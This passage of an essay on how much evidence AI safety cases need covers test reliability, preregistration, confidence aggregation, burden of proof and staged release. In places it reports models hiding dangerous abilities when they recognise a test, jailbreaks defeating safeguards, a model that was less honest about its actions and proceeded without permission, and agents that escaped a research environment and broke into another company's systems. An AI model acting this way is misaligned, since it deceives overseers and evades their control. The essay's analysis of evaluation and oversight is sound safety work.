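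A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has said developers should track whether their models do this. Suppose models with the dangerous ability recognize the test half the time and then hide the ability. The test that found it in 80% of such models would find it in only 40%, and a clean result would be about 1.7 times as likely from a model without the ability as from one with it, instead of five times. A second team that reran the same test would get the same misleading result, so independent checking solves this problem only if the second team uses a different test.

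### Fixing the plan and reporting everything

Drug regulators have learned to ask what a company planned to measure and whether it has reported all its trials. Both questions matter at least as much for AI, because a developer can run another version of a test in an afternoon. Suppose a developer runs five independent versions of a test that finds a dangerous ability 80% of the time. If the model has the ability, there is a 67% chance that at least one version misses it, and the developer could publish only that clean result. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. Five clean results are therefore strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a reader can't judge the strength of one clean result without knowing how many versions the developer ran.

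In July 2026 Navaie proposed a code of eight principles that would apply these lessons to AI safety research. Researchers would register their analysis plans in advance and report failures and null results. Navaie argues that they need stricter habits than other AI researchers because they have to show what a system can't be made to do, and because some mistakes would be irreversible. The requirements grow with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea need only label conjectures as conjectures, keep a simple record of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Someone whose claim will be used to justify releasing a model must follow all eight principles, including independent verification.

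Full disclosure could be dangerous if it included, say, the prompts that got a model to help with a weapon. Navaie would let researchers withhold such material or show it only to approved outsiders, if they publicly record what kind of material they withheld and when they will reconsider. Drug companies similarly publish trial protocols but not how to make the drug. A plan should also let testers follow up surprises. If a model does something alarming that testers hadn't planned to measure, they should report it and say that it was outside the plan.

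Navaie acknowledges that a company adopting the code alone would bear costs that its competitors avoided, so journals, funders or regulators would probably need to require it. Nobody has yet tested whether research that follows the code is more reliable.

### How current evaluations measure up

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed criteria for these evaluations, including reproducibility and validity outside the test conditions, when no quality standards existed. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offered advice on every stage from design to documentation. In September 2026, OpenAI was still calling for international standards to create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

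*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of the tests themselves. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues give the example of problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will do with large numbers.

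According to these figures, many benchmark developers don't report an error rate, but their benchmarks could still be informative. The review also stops at 2024 and covers tests of every kind, from code generation to medical exams, so tests of dangerous abilities in particular could be better or worse.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on safety cases and found similar gaps. Researchers often relied on red-teaming and stress tests without consistently stating how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence should be. At most a tenth of the studies connected a developer's claims to monitoring after release. But some are older works on safety arguments in general, so the review is only a rough guide to what AI companies do.

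Navaie looked for independent verification in ten papers on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with it runs from 0 to 27.8%, so more than a quarter could have it. Navaie also coded all the papers alone, and the interval doesn't account for coding mistakes. A study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is under way.

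The answer also depends on what counts as verification. In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. Three of the four research areas averaged 0.75 or 1 for independent verification, although Navaie describes the scores as near zero. Papers in this audit could earn points for releasing material that would help others verify their results, whereas the ten-paper pilot counted only checks that somebody had carried out. Alignment researchers seem more willing to release such material than to arrange independent checks.

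Companies that sign the European code must have independent external evaluators test their most advanced models, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is reasonable for the company but could leave a model without an outside check when few people know how to test it.

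### Whether evidence of danger needs a lower bar

If reviewers applied the four questions strictly, they would exclude much of the evidence developers now offer. There is a good argument for doing so. A developer that can choose its own tests has an incentive to choose ones the model will fail, and 40 uninformative reports can look like a thorough investigation. Because the developer has the burden of proof, excluding a weak test leaves the developer in the same position as before, with a model it hasn't shown to be safe.

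The argument against a strict bar is that weak tests can still detect danger. Suppose a crude test finds a dangerous ability in only 15% of the models that have it, but wrongly reports it in 1% of those that don't. Before the test, the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability. A clean result lowers this only to 8.7%, but a positive result raises it to 63%.

The crude test's positive result would still matter after a better test. Suppose the developer then runs an independent test that detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present, with the same 1% false alarm rate, and gets a clean result. A reviewer who counts both tests would put the chance that the model has the ability at 25%, while a reviewer who excluded the crude test for its high miss rate would put it at 2%.

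Evidence of safety and evidence of danger may therefore need to meet different standards. A test would count toward safety only if it had a known and reasonably low miss rate, a plan fixed in advance and an independent check, while any result that made danger more probable would count as evidence of it. FDA reviewers already do something similar when they consider flawed studies that conflict with a company's claim.

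Developers sometimes act on evidence of danger without waiting for outside confirmation. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If the company had required independent replication before counting those results, it would have had to delay the decision or ignore them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company may find it harder to act on weak evidence of danger in a model that its customers would like.

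A low bar for evidence of danger would also let in false alarms. If a developer ran 100 independent tests that each had a 1% rate of false alarms, 63% of harmless models would set off at least one false alarm. Reviewers therefore can't block a release over every alarm, but they can require the developer to answer each one in the safety case, either with a better test or with an explanation of what went wrong.

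A reviewer can fairly count the crude test only when it goes against the developer, because ignoring a clean result loses almost no information. Ignoring a clean result from the better test would be a mistake, because that result lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 2%. Reviewers should therefore work out how much each possible result would change their estimate of the danger, preferably before anyone runs the test. They should also agree on a list of tests with the developer at that stage, because developers have a reason to skip a crude test if they know it can only count against them.

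## Deciding how much confidence an AI safety case must give

After reviewers decide which tests and reports to count, they must decide whether the whole case is convincing enough to release the model. The law tells juries and drug regulators how convincing the evidence must be, but AI developers mostly have to choose their own standard. Requiring a very low failure rate in tests quickly becomes impractical because of the number of tests needed.

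### How much testing can show

Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean tests to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which is roughly n ≥ 3 / p.

A single failure raises the number of tests by more than half.

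| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

Even a failure rate of one in a million requests may be too high, because a model that handled 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

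These numbers hold only if the tests are independent and represent how people will use the system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the second condition is hard to meet even for conventional software. A program's reliability depends on where people use it. The same operating system crashes far more often at some sites than at others, and nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from tests at another.

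They were writing about systems such as flight controls, which were supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. To show this by the rule above, one copy of the software would have to run for more than 340,000 years without a failure. Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures appear first. In one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. A repair can also introduce a new fault. AI developers have the same problem when they retrain a model to remove a bad behavior, because retraining may change its other behavior.

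General-purpose AI meets neither condition. Testers often write a few dozen basic questions and vary the wording. If 3,000 tests come from 30 templates, and the model handles every version of a template the same way, the testers have in effect run only 30 tests. If the model passes them all, the result rules out only failure rates above about 10%.

Testers also cannot draw a representative sample of what people will ask a model that accepts almost any request. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for applying safety cases to advanced AI, warned that users may together spend far more effort than testers on finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Suppose one prompt in ten million is a jailbreak. Three million random tests would have a 74% chance of finding none. But once somebody finds one and posts it online, every attacker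 can use it, and the safeguards may fail in close to 100% of attacks.

Cheaper computing solves only part of the problem. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that testers could now simulate far more use, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the testing equipment could detect a failure. The same doubt applies to AI developers, who often use another model to grade the answers. If there is a 5% chance that the grader can't detect the dangerous behavior at all, a million more clean results will not reduce that chance.

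### How doubts add up

A safety case also depends on several claims, such as the five in the earlier hacking example. If each claim is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If they are not independent, the chance could be as low as 75%, if no two claims can be false together, or as high as 95%, if the claims can only be false all together. A developer who doesn't know how the claims are related needs 99% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the whole case.

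Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, when they worked through part of a safety case about hacking. That part had only seven components, but each needed 99.3% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%. They doubt that anyone could be so sure of claims about the future, and a full safety case would have many more components.

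A safety case gives more confidence when it has two separate arguments and only one needs to be right. Suppose a developer estimates an 80% chance that a model can't carry out an attack and an 80% chance that a filter would block the attempt. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 96%. But if both estimates come from the same red team, they may be wrong for the same reason, and the chance could be as low as 80%. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use different calculations depending on how independent the claims are.

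Confidence in a safety case is also different from the risk that the case describes. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and that if the case is wrong the chance is 10%. The overall chance is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.595%,

or about six times the figure in the safety case. Most of the danger comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. To bring the overall chance down to 0.2%, the developer would need about 99% confidence in the case. A strict limit on risk therefore means little unless reviewers also require high confidence in the argument that the model meets it.

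### Numbers, unanswered doubts and grades

To get the probabilities for these calculations, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise. They used language models in place of the experts so that other people could repeat the procedure. The repeated result could still be wrong, because models trained on similar material may make the same errors.

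Many safety engineers distrust such figures. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantified confidence and one a positive view. They also cite Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who reviewed methods for quantifying confidence and concluded that the methods "require further validation before they should be recommended" for deciding whether to put a critical system into use. People who proposed a method usually illustrated it with an example instead of testing it in an experiment or against past cases, and some methods gave implausible results.

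Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, expect it to avoid this criticism because they calculate probabilities only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, and they make cautious assumptions. But they say that the resulting figure for the whole case has little meaning by itself, and that people should use it only to compare versions of an argument or to see which doubts matter most. These uses are sensible, but they don't let a regulator check whether a case meets a 95% standard.

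Littlewood and Strigini defend probabilities more broadly, arguing that engineers who reject them still have to say which practices make accidents less likely, which is a question about probability. If the calculation shows that nobody can be very confident in a system before it goes into service, Littlewood and Strigini regard this as useful information, not as a fault in the method. The result is informative only if the inputs are reasonable. A developer could check its judgment by recording its confidence in many short-term claims, such as that no outsider will get past a filter this month, and counting how many come true. It could not check its confidence about rare catastrophes this way.

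The main requirement in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) is "indefeasible" confidence, which is not expressed as a number. It means that reviewers have searched thoroughly for objections and no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Suppose a developer says it could take a model offline within seven days of detecting a new kind of attack, and offers a successful drill as evidence. A reviewer might question whether the drill's records are accurate, whether a drill on a quiet day shows what would happen in a crisis, or whether staff have ignored the procedure before. The developer has to answer each objection or explain why it is too minor to matter.

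This requirement resembles Gardiner's account of legal proof, in which a party must rule out the realistic ways that its claim could be false. It has the same weakness, since reviewers can disagree about which doubts are credible. Small doubts that a developer has examined and accepted can also add up. For example, 50 doubts of 0.2% each could amount to a 10% chance that the case is wrong. The requirement's clear advantage over a bare percentage is that an outsider can read the list of objections and see what is missing.

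Reviewers could also grade arguments in words. Clymer and colleagues rated a type of argument "strong" if it could bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level by itself, "moderate" if it could do so only together with others, and "weak" if it could only supplement them. They also rated how practical each type was and whether it would still work for much more capable models. Arguments based on tests for dangerous abilities rated well on strength and practicality but poorly for more capable models, because a model that can do half of all mental work will probably have some of those abilities. None of their 16 example arguments got full marks on all three criteria.

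Grades are easier to assign honestly than percentages, but they hide how doubt accumulates. A safety case that rests on five claims may not deserve a "high" grade even if each claim does. A reviewer could reasonably grade each claim, publish the remaining objections, and use rough probabilities to check whether the claims are strong enough together.

### Where to set the bar

The most direct standard is a limit on the probability of harm. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance that a system causes a catastrophe while in use, and recommended lower limits for worse outcomes, as aviation does. By Kaplan's formula, 0.1% is right if a catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as losing the model's benefits. The limit must also account for how often companies release models, because twenty releases that each just meet it would together carry a risk of about 2%.

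AI developers tend to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards, because they can test whether a model finds security flaws but can't measure a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

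A company then has to decide how sure it must be that a model has crossed the line. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model needed these protections, but could no longer rule out the need as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking. By December 2025, it was planning as though its new models could reach the High level (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg).

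In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also required its strictest security for work involving the model, which put much of that work on hold until it met the new requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating only on September 1. *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

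Both companies acted on a possibility, which makes sense when adding an unnecessary safeguard does much less harm than lacking a necessary one. But safeguards still use resources. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

A company needs safeguards once its model crosses a capability threshold, but the threshold does not determine how good they must be. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and does not attach a probability to this phrase. The European Union's code of practice does not set a common limit on acceptable risk either. Companies that sign it define their own tiers of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for mistakes in their tests and failures in their safeguards,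 and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for meeting the European and Californian rules. It covers released models and, in some cases, the risk that models used inside the company will get around human oversight.

British workplace safety law offers a way to make "sufficiently" more precise. Employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which courts interpret as taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 0.5% to 0.2%. The developer should adopt it because it would prevent $30 million of expected harm a year. The developer could refuse a further safeguard that cost $500 million a year and lowered the chance to 0.1%, because it would prevent only $10 million of expected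 harm a year.

Under this test, a company that has met a risk limit must still reduce risk further if it can do so cheaply. By itself, though, the test would allow a very dangerous model if no affordable safeguard existed. British regulators therefore also treat some risks as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them. An AI regulator could likewise use capability thresholds to decide which models need close review, reject any whose risk exceeds a set maximum, and apply the British test to decide how much further developers must reduce the risk of the rest.

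Competition can lower the confidence a company requires before releasing a model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This has some logic, because a second dangerous model adds less harm than the first, but it still adds some, for example by giving attackers another system to try. If every company had the same exception, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

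### Who has to prove what, and to whom

When the evidence is this uncertain, whichever side has the burden of proof will often lose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two views of who should have it. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can intervene. He wants tests that would convince the public, such as a randomized trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should have to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". The British government's AI Security Institute has said that present tests cannot certify a system as safe. These tests often can't prove that a system is dangerous either.

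In one narrow situation, OpenAI puts the burden of proof on staff who want to continue an activity. If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during research, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is harder to apply to release decisions, because holding back a product over every unresolved doubt would mean never releasing one.

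The company that must show a model is safe to release usually also judges whether it has done so. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. California's law on advanced AI lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend this arrangement in *Trust but Verify* (2026) as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules. Britain's AISI is working with companies on good practice but is not trying to impose requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Neither approach requires a company to get outside approval before a release.

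Companies have begun to let outsiders examine their models and safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements to do this with four research organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions.

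*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the choice of assessors but points out that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. The assessors can embarrass the company, but the agreements do not appear to let them stop a release, so their role is closer to that of an expert witness than a judge.

Clymer and colleagues proposed a more adversarial process, in which independent experts write a "risk case" against the model and a regulator considers it alongside the developer's safety case. They drew on the FDA's public committees as one example. The proposal addresses the main weakness of safety cases, that a developer may leave out a danger and reviewers may not notice. As with Biddle's proposal for drugs, the two sides would need comparable resources. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators fund the experts, who would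 also need access to the model.

Courts may judge a developer after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lawsuits can give companies a reason to be careful, but they are a poor substitute for a decision before release when the possible harm is too large for any company to pay for.

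### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that can't be confident enough for a full release can start with a smaller one. Littlewood and Strigini recognized this option for software, where a regulator could openly accept a less strict requirement early in a system's life, as a political decision about acceptable risk, instead of pretending that the evidence showed more than it did. OpenAI now moves models from isolated research systems to its own employees and then to the public. During research, when it knows least about a model's behavior, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own good behavior and on controls built into the product. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also give some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

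Early stages provide evidence from real use. If 1,000 trusted users each make 20 requests a day for 30 days, the developer can observe 600,000 requests. If none causes a serious failure and the requests are treated as independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such users is below 1 in 200,000. At 100 million requests a day, a rate near that limit could still mean about 500 failures daily. The result also provides almost no evidence about attackers, since trusted users have little reason to attack the model.

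A developer can't always reverse a stage of release. Within minutes, it can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded or stolen. It also can't undo an attack or retrieve instructions that somebody has copied. Staged release therefore works best for harms that are small at first and easy to detect, such as those caused by a model exceeding the user's instructions. It works poorly for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, because the first sign of failure could be an attack with that weapon.

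The first stage can be dangerous too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's research environment, before any decision about release. OpenAI then stopped relying on isolation alone and began monitoring all internal uses that involve tools. It also paused some training for two weeks in August. Anthropic argued at the time that it did not need a similar pause as long as its own safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A safety case that covered only public release would not have addressed this risk. The definition in Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) supports a separate case for each stage, since it requires a system to be acceptably safe in a given context.

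Withholding a model is easier to reverse than releasing it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. When a delay loses two months of a product's benefits and a mistaken release could do lasting harm, the company can reasonably demand stronger evidence.

Clymer and colleagues would have outside auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and withdraw approval when new evidence undermines it. As with accelerated approval of drugs, this would work only if someone other than the developer could enforce the withdrawal. The conditions for withdrawal should also be set before release, because a company will find it harder to withdraw a model once millions of customers depend on it.

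### Where courts and drug trials are poor guides

Clymer and colleagues describe their proposal as putting AI systems "on trial", but a criminal trial presumes the defendant innocent. If reviewers presumed that a model was safe and demanded proof of danger beyond a reasonable doubt, they would release almost every model. A trial also usually concerns past events. Frank Addington's commitment hearing is a closer comparison because the jury had to predict whether he would be dangerous. But the state carried the burden of proof there because he stood to lose his liberty, and a company's interest in selling a product is a much weaker reason to make reviewers prove that a model is dangerous.

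Drug approval rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it relies on trials that AI developers can't copy. Patients in a trial can be reasonably similar to those who will take the drug later, and nobody searches for the one patient in ten million whom it would kill. Patients' reactions are also largely independent, so a rare side effect harms a few people at a time and doctors can notice the pattern. In contrast, a single flaw in a widely used AI model can affect all its users at once. A drug regulator can accept that a small share of its approvals will be mistakes, but a low error rate is not reassuring if one mistake could be a catastrophe.

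Models also change much faster than drugs. A pill approved today will contain the same chemical in ten years, so a five-year confirmatory trial can still inform doctors. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months after the first Astra model received its Critical rating. Hardly anyone would still be using either model by the end of a five-year study, so evidence gathered after release is useful mainly if it arrives within weeks or if developers can show that it applies to the next model.
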